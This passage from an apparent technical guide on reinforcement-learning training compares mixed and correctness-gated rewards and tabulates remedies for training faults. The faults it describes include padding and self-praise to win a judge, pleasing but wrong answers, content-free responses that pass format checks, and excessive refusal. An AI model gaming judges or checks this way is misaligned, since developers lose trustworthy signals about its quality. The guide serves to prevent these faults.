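With the mixed reward, the charming wrong answer ranks above the curt correct one, and training makes it more probable. The gate reverses their order and still ranks the clear explanation above the bare number. Giving the verifier more than half of the total weight would also rank every correct answer above every wrong one, as long as $s$ stays between 0 and 1. Many reward models produce unbounded scores, which developers need to rescale before using either formula. Otherwise, a large negative score could give a correct answer a lower gated reward than a wrong one.

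A gate also has drawbacks. When no answer in a group is correct, the model gets no training signal from that group, even about tone, and a good answer wrongly marked incorrect gets no reward. The judge's biases still affect the ranking of correct answers, so the model can learn to pad them if the judge favours length. A gate also works only on requirements that can be checked, so it can enforce a story's word limit but can't protect the story's quality.

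### Choosing a first remedy

The remedies below are for faults that a before-and-after comparison has traced to training rather than to the serving software. Most of their drawbacks were measured in only one or two experiments on small models, so developers should measure them again on their own model.

| Observed fault | First remedy | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages in the trace | A language-consistency reward | Slightly lower coding scores in DeepSeek's 7B test; lower performance in runs on Chinese and German problems |
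| Nonsense words in the trace | A lower sampling temperature during training | More similar samples, so more groups without a learning signal |
| Unhelpful or dull chat | Chat prompts in the same run, with a reward model on the final answer | Weaker instruction following: IFEval fell from 72.3 to 57.1 in one RLMT run |
| Padding and self-praise after preference training | Pairwise comparison instead of absolute scores | A judge's reading of two responses for every comparison |
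| Pleasing but wrong answers | A gate on correctness | No signal when every answer fails; no credit for correct answers that the verifier rejects |
| Ignored format instructions | Prompts with constraints that a program checks | Responses that pass the check but have no content, unless a judge also reads them |
| Guesses at unanswerable questions | Unanswerable versions of 10% of the training problems | GSM8K accuracy fell from 90% to 85% in one model; possible overuse of "I don't know" |
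| Confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones | A reward for accurate stated confidence (RLCR) | About 0.9 points of accuracy |
| Fewer distinct correct solutions | An earlier stopping point | 0.4 points of single-attempt accuracy in one comparison |
| More compliance with harmful requests | A safety reward on the trace and the answer, with harmless prompts included | Not measured separately; excessive refusal is the main risk |
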